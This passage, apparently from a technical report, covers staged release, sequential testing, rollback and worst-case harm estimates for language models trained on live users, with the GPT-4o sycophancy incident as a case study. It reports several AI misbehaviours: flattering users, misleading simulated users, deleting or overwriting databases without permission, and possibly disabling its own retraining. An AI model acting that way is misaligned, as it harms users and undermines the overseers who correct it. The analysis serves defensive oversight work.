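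Their main experiments test this way of collecting data but not SafePE as a whole. Working in blocks has a drawback in a live service, because if the baseline runs in the morning and a new action runs in the evening, a difference between morning and evening users will look like a difference between the actions. SafePE also starts with a fixed list of actions, while a model in training keeps producing new ones.

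### When past gains pay for later harm

A cumulative limit lets a system's past performance offset later failures. Suppose the system in the running example has averaged 0.65 over 100,000 interactions. Its total is 65,000, which is 8,000 more than required. A faulty version that always failed could then serve about 14,000 interactions before the total fell below the limit.

Garcelon and colleagues also describe a looser form of CLUCB2 that has to meet the limit only at regular checkpoints. This reduces regret because the system can offset early losses with later baseline interactions. With a checkpoint every 10,000 interactions, all 500 experiments could come first, so the first 500 users might all get a useless answer.

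Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, set the limit for each episode, meaning one complete run of a task. Their StepMix algorithm blends the baseline with a policy that explores more, and adjusts the blend so that a pessimistic estimate of its value stays above the limit. Gains from earlier episodes don't permit a larger loss in the current one. This stricter rule makes the constraint term in the regret bound 1 + Δ/κ times as large as under the cumulative limit, where κ is the permitted loss per episode and Δ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy. With κ = 0.03 and Δ = 0.05, the factor is about 2.7. It grows as the limit gets tighter, although the paper describes it as a small constant.

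The StepMix paper argues that a limit on each episode can keep a robot from damaging itself while it learns to walk. But the limit applies to expected reward, so it controls the risk each user faces without guaranteeing each user a good result. For example, suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time but is replaced by a useless one in a random 5% of episodes. The expected reward in every episode is 0.57, which would meet a limit of 0.57 even though one user in twenty gets the useless version. StepMix also needs a finite list of situations, so it would not work for open-ended text.

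### When losses fall on a few users

None of these limits controls which users bear the losses. In the running example, a system could run all its experiments on the same 5% of users, fail every time, and still meet the cumulative limit.

A developer can apply the constraint separately to each group, or even to each user, as the joke experiment did. But each group must then build its own budget. If ten groups of equal size share no data, the constraint part of the regret bound becomes about ten times as large and the ordinary part about three times as large. With per-user limits, a person who uses the service twice a week would wait ten weeks for a first experiment. Separate limits also protect only the groups the developer has thought to define.

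### When rewards are late, false or unstable

The algorithms add each reward to the total as soon as the interaction ends. If the real outcome takes a week to appear, a developer can count each experiment as worth zero until then. This keeps losses within the limit, but it also caps experiments at 5% of interactions in the first week, however well the new actions are doing.

False rewards are harder to handle. If customers thank the model in 65% of cases but it has succeeded in only 50%, the recorded budget grows while the true average falls below 0.57. A developer who knows that feedback overstates success by at most 10 percentage points can subtract 0.10 from each lower bound. But then, even if an action succeeds 65% of the time and its feedback is accurate, the model could never choose it in more than 60% of interactions.

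Most of the guarantees also assume that an action's average reward stays the same for similar requests. Wu and colleagues offer a variant that drops this assumption for the new actions. It counts the rewards received so far and experiments only when the total would stay above the limit even with a next reward of zero. The part of its regret bound that comes from the constraint rises from the order of KL/(αμ₀) to KL²/(αμ₀)², more than 33 times as much in the example. They don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid that increase.

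Even this variant assumes that the baseline's reward is fixed. If requests get harder and the baseline's success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50, a limit of 0.57 may be impossible to meet. If requests get easier, the limit becomes too lax. The developer therefore has to re-estimate μ₀ from the live traffic that the baseline handles, which adds another margin of error.

### Use with a language model

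None of these papers tests its method on a deployed language model. One obstacle is the number of possible actions. In most of these bounds, the extra loss from caution grows in proportion to the number of actions, and a language model can give an almost unlimited number of responses. A more realistic use is to choose from a short list, such as whether an agent should ask or act, or which of three system prompts to use.

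A developer could also treat a whole candidate version as one new action. If the candidate is as good as the baseline in the running example, it needs about 40,000 interactions before it can serve everyone. That takes four days at 10,000 requests a day, and a training loop that produces a new version every five hours would have made about 19 more by then. At the traffic of Cursor's Tab, it takes about nine seconds. But heavy traffic doesn't shorten the wait for delayed feedback. If a fault takes a week to appear, the candidate will have handled 5% of that week's requests, or 140 million, by then.

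## Releasing in stages and rolling back

A candidate can pass every test and still fail in real use, so developers usually give it to a few users first. In a staged release, the developer enlarges that group step by step as long as the evidence stays good. If the evidence turns bad, the developer rolls back the release, returning users to an earlier version.

### How a staged release works

A simple plan has four steps:

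1. Choose 1% of users at random to receive the candidate. Choose another 1% as a comparison group, who keep the incumbent.
2. Write down in advance what to measure, how large a loss will stop the release, what evidence will allow the next stage, and how long a stage may last.
3. Compare the two groups over the same hours.
4. If no stop rule applies, raise the candidate's share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%.

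Choosing users at random keeps the groups alike, whereas volunteers for early access may be more skilled or more forgiving than other users. Each user should keep the same version throughout a stage, so that the model doesn't change halfway through a long task. The rules for release need to be written down before the results arrive, because a team that wants to release can nearly always find some measure on which its candidate did well.

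In the earlier example, a fault in one Tab request in 10,000 spoiled about 1,700 requests an hour. If the new version handled only 1% of requests, the fault would spoil about 17 an hour. But a stage can reveal only the faults that appear while it lasts. If a service with a five-hour cycle splits that time equally among four stages, each stage lasts 75 minutes.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

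Every hour of delay exposes more users to a fault, so developers want to check the results continuously. But repeated checks make an ordinary significance test raise more false alarms. At the usual 5% level, the test raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between identical versions only if the developer checks once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. The measured difference fluctuates randomly as data come in, so each extra check is another opportunity for it to cross the significance threshold. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With unlimited checks, it rises to 100%, as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out.

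In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs, while their sequential test raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated surveys with a check after every ten respondents.

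A false alarm makes the developer withdraw a good version. Lindon and colleagues at Netflix add that engineers then search for faults that don't exist and stop trusting the test. Peeking at the results to decide when to release is more dangerous for users, because a developer who releases a candidate the first time it looks significantly better will release many that aren't better.

### Tests that stay valid at every check

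A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were the same. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) defines a stricter kind, the always-valid p-value, for continuously monitored tests. If the versions are the same, the chance that this p-value falls to 5% or below at any point in the test is at most 5%.

One way to achieve this is to divide the 5% among all possible checks, as a developer can do with a series of gates. Netflix uses a tighter formula. Suppose a developer estimates what share of outcomes lies below any given value. With n observations and an error rate α, the margins are

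ordinary: √[ln(2/α)/(2n)]

sequential: 0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α))/n]

With 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, the ordinary margin is 4.3 percentage points and the sequential margin is 8.7, so the sequential test needs about four times as much data for the same precision. In return, the developer can stop as soon as there is enough evidence. By this formula, the test detects a fault that shifts outcomes by 50 percentage points after about 120 observations of each version, a five-point shift after about 13,000, and a half-point shift after about 1.3 million.

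Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions instead of averages. One of Netflix's main measures is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. A change could leave the average delay the same while people with slow connections, who are already the most likely to cancel, wait much longer. The test draws a margin of error around each version's entire distribution and raises an alarm if there is any point where the two margins don't overlap.

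At Netflix, the test took 11 seconds to detect a software bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. In another case, it took 65 seconds to detect a small increase in the delay. The company's older method, which checked the results only once, would have needed 30 minutes or more.

A test that can stop only by raising an alarm would usually run forever on a good version. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stop rule, which ends the test once the difference between the versions is, with high confidence, smaller than a chosen tolerance. For a tolerance of two percentage points and an error rate of 1%, the test needs at most about 370,000 observations of each version. A version that received 1% of the requests to Cursor's Tab would reach that number in a little over two hours. A service with 10,000 requests a day, split evenly between the versions, would need 74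 days.

*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial service at Adobe built on the same principle and tried on thousands of real experiments. The statistics are therefore ready for practical use. Deciding what to count is harder, because a flattering answer, unlike a failed video, leaves no entry in a log. Even at Netflix, tests take much longer when the events are infrequent, such as plays on a rarely used device, and people's habits may change in the meantime.

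### Choosing the next share from a risk budget

Apple's App Store lets app makers release an update over seven days on a fixed schedule. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead calculates each stage's size from the results so far. The developer chooses a budget B, the largest total loss to accept, and a probability δ of exceeding it. The loss is the difference between what the exposed users experienced and what they would have experienced with the old version, estimated from the comparison group.

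The rule works as follows:

1. Divide δ among the stages. With ten stages and δ = 5%, each stage gets 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.51%.
2. Predict the total effect on everyone exposed so far plus m new users, along with the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. Choose the largest m for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within the stage's allowance. For an allowance of 0.51%, this means

predicted total effect − 2.57 × its standard deviation ≥ −B

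4. Never expose more than half the users in a stage, since an even split gives the most precise comparison. If no m qualifies, expose nobody.

In one of their simulated settings, 500 users arrive at each of ten stages, the budget is 500, and the developer knows almost nothing about the new version in advance. Individual results vary by about 3.2 points. The formula then allows just 13 users in the first stage. The second stage depends on how those 13 fared compared with the others:

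| Average difference in stage one | Users exposed in stage two |
|---|---|
| 1 point better | 250 (the maximum) |
| No difference | 206 |
| 1 point worse | about 140 |

Even in the last row, the rule exposes ten times as many users as before, because the evidence from 13 people is weak and most of the budget remains. The rule keeps the loss within the budget but doesn't minimize it, so a developer also needs a rule for stopping the release of a version that is clearly worse.

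In 5,000 simulated releases, losses exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, within the 5% allowed. This held for several kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no results and results with occasional extreme values. The rule failed when the new version got worse at every stage, because it predicts each stage from earlier ones. Li and colleagues expected this failure. It is serious for a model that trains on its own users, because the model's effect can worsen if training continues during the release or if harm builds up with continued use. Freezing the candidate until its release is complete stops the training but not the buildup of harm.

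Li and colleagues also let a developer hold back part of the budget. In simulations where a version was harmful at first but improved, this sped up the release later on, because enough budget remained to expose more users once the effect turned positive. A similar schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement for a real six-stage release.

### Detecting rare harms

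The first stage of a release can miss rare harms, as a baseline's record can, and it provides less data. If reviewers read 2,500 conversations and find no harmful ones, the true rate could still be about 0.12%. At that rate, they would have a 5% chance of finding none (0.9988²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a million conversations a day, about 1,200 would be harmful.

Detecting an increase in a rare harm takes even more data. If the incumbent causes harm in one conversation in 10,000 and the candidate in two in 10,000, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 120,000 conversations with each version.

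An important problem can affect only a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, the equivalent of 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random group of 2,500 users would include fewer than two such people on average, and would have a 17% chance of including none. Many of these people may have had symptoms regardless of what the model did, so a developer would have to detect a change in this low rate.

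Automated classifiers can check far more conversations than people can. Suppose one catches every harmful conversation but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1,200 of a million conversations were harmful, about nine in ten flags would be false. The classifier is still useful for comparing versions. If only the candidate causes these harms, the difference in flag rates reaches two standard errors after about 60,000 conversations with each version. But developers have to know what kind of harm to look for before they can build the classifier.

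### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. GPT-4o, the default model at the time, had received five major updates in about a year, so it was not in a fast loop of training on live users. But this update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed in unusual detail.

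The main reward signal, which had been limiting GPT‑4o's flattery, failed first. OpenAI believes a combination of changes weakened it, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The release gate failed next, because none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Scores on fixed tests were generally good. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

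The small A/B test then favoured the update. Such tests at OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they missed the same problem as the reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, report that OpenAI had compared several candidates and that users of the winner, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily. If flattery brings people back, choosing a candidate by how often users return selects for flattery again after training.

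Human testers came closest to stopping the release. OpenAI says some found the model's behaviour slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its over-the-top validation and opened a chat channel about sycophancy, the technical term for such flattery. If their account is right, the company had detected the fault and its decision process failed. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' judgement and released the update.

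OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, which left little time to learn from early users. A slower release judged by the same measures might not have helped, because the update did well on them. A sequential test would only have confirmed the gain sooner. More time could have helped if the flattery had begun to annoy users, or if OpenAI had read early conversations to look for it.

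After the update, users complained publicly, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without new weights. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The monitoring worked, but only after the update had reached everyone on a service with 500 million weekly users.

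The version OpenAI restored also had problems, so it was not a trustworthy baseline. OpenAI described its responses as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and dating from late March, was also too flattering. They say the company kept it because going further back would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its fixed tests and A/B tests, add tests for flattery, and announce even subtle updates. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before release.

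OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) explains that the company trained the model to flatter less by scoring answers for flattery and using the score as a reward signal. On fixed tests, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. If training and testing used the same scoring method, part of that drop could come from the model learning to get better scores without flattering less. A preliminary measurement on live traffic is better evidence, and it showed 69% less flattery among free users and 75% less among paying users.

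OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes how the company later worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added new tests, including one for emotional reliance. It reports that responses falling short of the desired behaviour were 65–80% less common in the default model of 3 October than in that of 15 August.

The company has therefore filled the specific gap in its tests, but these figures don't show whether a tester's unease would now stop a release with good numbers, which is what mattered in April. The pressure for good numbers also remains. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and shared a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

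### What a rollback must restore

A rollback has to restore the old system prompt, filters and tools along with the old weights. OpenAI adjusted the prompt for the version it restored, so users did not get back exactly the service they had in March. Other parts of the system may also have learned from how people used the faulty version. GPT-5, for instance, has a router that picks a model for each request, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as users switching models. If only the language model were rolled back, such a router would still reflect usage of the faulty version.

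Developers also need to check stored memories when they roll back a model. If a flattering model has noted that a user is a brilliant investor, the restored model will read that note and may act on it. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made flattery worse. Deleting every note from the faulty period would remove the errors, but also things users deliberately asked the model to remember. A developer who labels each note with the model version that wrote it can at least set the doubtful ones aside for review.

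The developer should save the optimiser's state with each version of the model and restore it along with the weights. Many optimisers move the weights along a running average of recent gradients. At a common setting, each new average is 90% the old average and 10% the latest gradient. If the developer restores the weights but keeps this average, it will continue to move them in the faulty direction. The remaining pushes shrink by a tenth at each step (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + …) and can add up to nine full steps.

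Finally, the developer has to remove the data that users of the faulty version produced from the training set. The data are worth keeping elsewhere, since the developer can use them to work out what went wrong and to test future candidates. Any later version built on the faulty one is also suspect, as is any reward model trained on those users' reactions. The developer also has to correct the reward before training resumes, or the loop may produce the same fault again.

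A fixed baseline that already serves 1% of users makes rolling back easier, because the developer knows its whole system works with current traffic. The developer still needs enough spare computing capacity to expand it a hundredfold.

### Automatic and human-triggered rollback

An automatic rollback starts when a measurement crosses a limit set in advance. It suits faults that software can count reliably, such as crashes, invalid tool calls or a sharp drop in the share of responses that edit code. It can take effect within seconds, at any hour, before the team has agreed on the cause. Netflix was more cautious and had its system alert developers when it found a regression.

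False alarms limit how many measurements can be allowed to trigger a rollback. Sequential tests allow repeated checks of one measurement, but they don't correct for checking many different ones. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 1% false alarm rate, a harmless release has an 18% chance of triggering a rollback. At 1,750 releases a year, that would be about 320 needless rollbacks. Dividing a total error rate of 1% among the 20 measurements reduces the number to at most about 18 a year, but each test then needs more data to detect a real fault.

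When nobody has measured a fault, as with GPT-4o's flattery, people have to trigger the rollback themselves. This takes longer than an automatic rollback, and they may be reluctant to withdraw a popular version. A developer can make the decision easier by letting a few designated people stop a release on suspicion and requiring evidence only to resume it. An unnecessary pause loses a few hours of improvement, but a fault left in place keeps reaching users and entering the training data.

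Either kind of rollback should also pause automatic releases. Otherwise the loop could replace the restored version a few hours later with a new candidate descended from the faulty one. Stopping a fault before release avoids the need for a rollback. Pioneer Agent's discarded iterations, for example, never reached a user.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Rolling back a model changes only its future answers. It can't recall an email an agent has sent, and a deleted file can be restored only if someone kept a copy. It also can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice, such as stopping a medicine or investing their savings.

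Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that a conversation can be part of a harm that no later version of the model can repair, although the model may not have caused every crisis. They don't measure the harm from the April update, which was live for only a few days.

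Users' habits also outlast the model version they formed them with. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5, some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. By the end of November 2025, customers could choose a friendlier personality. When a model is trained on its live users, such habits could undermine a rollback. Users accustomed to praise may give the restored version poor ratings, and training on those ratings would push the model back towards flattery.

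Developers can reduce permanent damage by limiting what a candidate model may do in the first stages of release. It could draft emails without sending them, or move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them. If developers log which version handled each session, they can also find and warn the people who received faulty answers, which may still help those who have not yet acted on them.

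## Estimating the worst case before release

Since a rollback can't undo all harm, a developer should estimate before each release how much damage the new model could do until someone corrects it. The developer can do this without predicting what will go wrong, by assuming that training has produced the worst model the limits allow and counting the conversations it would spoil.

### The calculation for one update

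Suppose each conversation either succeeds or fails. Then

expected extra failures ≤ conversations per day × share receiving the update × days until correction × largest possible fall

If a service with a million conversations a day limits each update to a KL divergence of 0.01, a single update could lower the success rate by about 7 percentage points.

| Release | Conversations reached | Expected extra failures, at most |
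|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for six hours | 2,500 | 175 |
| 1% of users for four days | 40,000 | 2,800 |
| All users for six hours | 250,000 | 17,500 |
| All users for four days | 4,000,000 | 280,000 |

The share of users makes the biggest difference here, a factor of 100, compared with 16 for time. Tightening the distance limit is much less effective, because the possible fall shrinks only with the square root of the KL divergence. A hundredfold reduction would need a limit 10,000 times as strict, and the model would barely learn.

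Developers choose the share and the distance limit used in the estimate, but they have to guess how long a fault will go unnoticed. They can avoid guessing by making the release expire, so that users return to the incumbent after six hours unless someone approves an extension.

The four-day figures also assume that the loop stops after the faulty update. If the developer keeps releasing a new version to everyone every five hours and measures each one only against its predecessor, up to 2.6 million of the four million conversations could be extra failures. Applying the same limit to the distance from a fixed baseline would keep the maximum at 280,000.

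### The worst case for a small group

Suppose 0.1% of conversations, or 1,000 a day, are with people asking whether to stop taking a medicine. Because the limit applies to an average, the divergence in these conversations can reach 10 if the model's answers in all the others stay the same. That is enough to turn nearly every good answer into a bad one.

In a full release lasting four days, all 4,000 of these conversations could fail. A developer who applied the 7-point limit to this group would expect at most 280 failures. The overall worst case is still 280,000 failures, because that total already includes these 4,000.

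A 1% release for six hours would reach only two or three people in the group, so it would do them little harm but also reveal almost nothing about them. The developer therefore needs a separate estimate of how long a fault affecting this group would last. If the developer took 30 days to notice the fault, up to 30,000 conversations could fail. A KL limit of 0.01 on the group's own conversations would reduce that maximum to about 2,100.

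A budget for harmful updates can miss the same problem. Zhou and colleagues count an update as unsafe only if it lowers the average value across the whole population, so an update that fails this group but slightly helps everyone else would not count against their budget.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can understate the worst case, because the safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose a gate, a monitor and a loss cap each miss 10% of faulty updates. If their failures were independent, all three would miss only one faulty update in 1,000.

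But suppose all three use the same reward signal, and 5% of faulty updates do harm that doesn't show up in it. Those updates get past all three safeguards, so the combined miss rate is about 5%, fifty times the first estimate. A fourth safeguard using the same signal would hardly reduce it. If a check based on other evidence caught half of the hidden faults, the rate would fall to about 2.5%.

Customers who politely thank a model after a failed booking would cause this kind of shared failure. Their thanks would raise the candidate's score at the gate, reassure the monitor's operators and add to the budget for further experiments. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well in its A/B test for a similar reason.

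A separate grader doesn't solve the problem if it makes the same mistakes as the model. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, asks manufacturers in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) whether errors in the reference answers are independent of or positively correlated with the device's errors.

Suppose a model and the grader scoring its test each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, so the test understates the model's true accuracy of 90%. If they get the same questions wrong, they always agree, and the model scores 100%.

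For the worst-case calculation, developers should rely only on limits that hold even if the reward is wrong, such as a 1% share and a measured distance limit. An alarm based on user ratings can't be relied on in that case, so something else has to limit the time until correction, such as an expiry date or a scheduled reading of conversations.

### Recoverable losses and irreversible acts

The calculation also counts all failures equally, even though some can't be undone. A better model can later make up for many bad suggestions, but not for a deleted database with no backup.

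A KL limit gives little protection against rare acts of this kind. Suppose the incumbent deletes a database without permission in one conversation in a million. A limit of 0.01 on KL(candidate ‖ incumbent) would let the candidate do so in about one conversation in 640. Over four days of full release, the expected number of deletions could rise from 4 to about 6,300. Even the 1% release, stopped after six hours, could cause about four deletions.

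Capping the ratio of the candidate's probabilities to the incumbent's at two would hold the four-day figure to about eight. If eight is still too many, the developer needs a control outside the model, such as a permission system that blocks deletion until the user confirms it. Such a control works however badly training went, but it has to cover every route to the same result, because an agent that can't delete a database may still be able to overwrite it.

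### When retraining may be enough

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want (alignment), has made a theoretical case for simply continuing to train if no single act can do serious damage. In *Low-stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

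Let ρ be the largest difference in value that one decision can make, k the delay, in decisions, before the model has learned from the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to the order of

ρk√T

The product ρk is the damage the model can do before retraining, much like the worst case for one update.

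The argument has three steps:

1. Value each decision on the assumption that the system will behave well from then on. The total loss is then the sum of the losses from individual decisions.
2. Train on the true values of the decisions as they arise. If the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false low points, ordinary gradient training keeps this sum to the order of ρk√T.
3. The sum grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

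When requests change, the model does badly until it has learned from the new ones. If the stakes are low, its mistakes during that period do little harm, so the developer doesn't need to foresee every difficult request.

The average loss can shrink slowly. If we treat each five-hour version as one decision and ignore the constant in the formula, the average loss is at most 10% of the largest possible loss after 100 versions (about three weeks) and at most 1% after 10,000 versions (nearly six years).

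The argument depends on a perfect objective, which a live loop doesn't have. Christiano chose the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and he doesn't claim to have solved it. If users thank a model for bookings that actually failed, and the model learns from those thanks, it will get worse however quickly it retrains.

The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss functions aren't convex. Christiano still expects a similar result. He argues that if training can't find the best possible model, that limits the well-behaved system in the comparison too. The experiments he knew of also broadly fitted the theory. But the collapses in Qi and colleagues' maths tests suggest that the result depends on how the developer limits the updates.

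A commenter on Christiano's post objects that it sets aside inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. The low-stakes assumption, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or take resources from people, rules out the worst consequences. But if a system could do either, its first serious failure might also disable the retraining meant to correct it.

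Christiano acknowledges that low-stakes decisions can still lead to disaster if people don't understand what the AI is doing. Things could then get worse through thousands of small changes, none of them alarming on its own. For example, a model could make its users slightly more dependent on it each week.

Another comment says the low-stakes problem is mostly solved. That seems premature for models trained on user feedback, since feedback from simulated users has repeatedly led models to mislead them in conversations where each answer mattered little. Christiano's argument applies better to Cursor's Tab, whose suggestions a programmer can see and reject, than to an agent that can send money.

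### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators of medical devices already ask manufacturers to plan for changes before making them. A 2022 US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. National Law Review dates the first guidance on such plans for AI devices to 4 December 2024 and the final version to 18 August 2025.

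The final version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. The 2024 edition explains each part in detail.

The plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer should state how often updates will happen, whether they will install automatically, and whether all devices will receive the same version. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limiting what may change.

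The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against a series of small declines. The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will test high-risk groups and how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. Reusing a test set would be a serious problem for a loop that tests 1,750 candidates a year.

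The manufacturer sets the acceptance limits in advance. If a version misses them and the cause lies within the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that change.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor warns of sudden deterioration in a patient. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the monitor's sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets these conditions needs no new application. In another scenario, retraining also enables the monitor to predict deterioration before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan didn't include it or a way to test it.

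The guidance isn't binding, but an approved plan has legal force, and departing from the plan can make a device illegal to sell. The FDA doesn't ask for a worst-case count of failures, but one would fit in the impact assessment, which covers the risks of each change and of all the changes together.

### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them, as *Recital 128* also explains.

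Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, stresses that despite the exemption for learning, changes that go beyond the original risk assessment could still be a substantial modification. It gives the borderline case of a recruitment system that an employer regularly retrains on the past year's applications, which might, as a side effect, change how accuracy differs between demographic groups.

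Another of CERRE's examples shows how a worst-case estimate can leave out harm that an update causes through other systems. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. An approved update makes the first system more accurate but changes what a given score means. The second system may then miss patients who are deteriorating, even though nobody has changed it. A developer who counted only the first system's failures would see an improvement.

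The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 changed the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

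Even then, many live training loops will fall outside these rules. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment against which to judge a change, and continued learning doesn't by itself make a coding assistant high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems can't assume that a trial on real users counts as exempt research, because the Act's research exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 provides a regulated route for such tests.

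### Whether pre-release evaluation is becoming obsolete

In a 2026 opinion column in Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal argues that continual learning will defeat the current approach to AI safety. If a model's weights keep changing after release, test results describe the model only as it was when it was tested. The columnist cites an MIT experiment in which a small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% of them by training on notes it had written itself. A model could therefore acquire dangerous abilities while still too small to attract regulators' attention, and could also forget its safety training.

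The columnist is right that one evaluation isn't enough. If each update may lower the success rate by 7 points, the original test result guarantees nothing after 15 updates, or about three days if the model is updated every five hours. But Composer's developers test every version before releasing it, so evaluation is still useful there as a recurring task. The FDA's plans go further, because the agency reviews the process for producing and testing future versions as well as the first version.

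Limiting how far the model can move from the tested version also keeps some of the original evidence relevant, though less for rare harms. With a KL limit of 0.01, a failure rate of 10% cannot rise above 17%, but a harm that occurred in one conversation in 10,000 could become nearly forty times as common.

The argument is strongest for models that would change during use or learn separately for each customer. The columnist imagines a law firm whose model learns from every document and correction until it becomes expert at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit. Nobody could test every version of such a model before someone used it. The developer could only test the learning process, restrict what it may change and check the model regularly afterwards.

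The columnist proposes that developers build safety measures that survive continued training, and that the businesses deploying the models be strictly liable for any harm, however careful they were. Strict liability would give a law firm or hospital a strong reason to monitor what its model learns. But compensation comes after the harm, so it can't replace limits on irreversible acts. Splitting responsibility between developer and deployer also doesn't fit a training loop like Cursor's, where one company trains the model, releases it and decides which user reactions it learns from.
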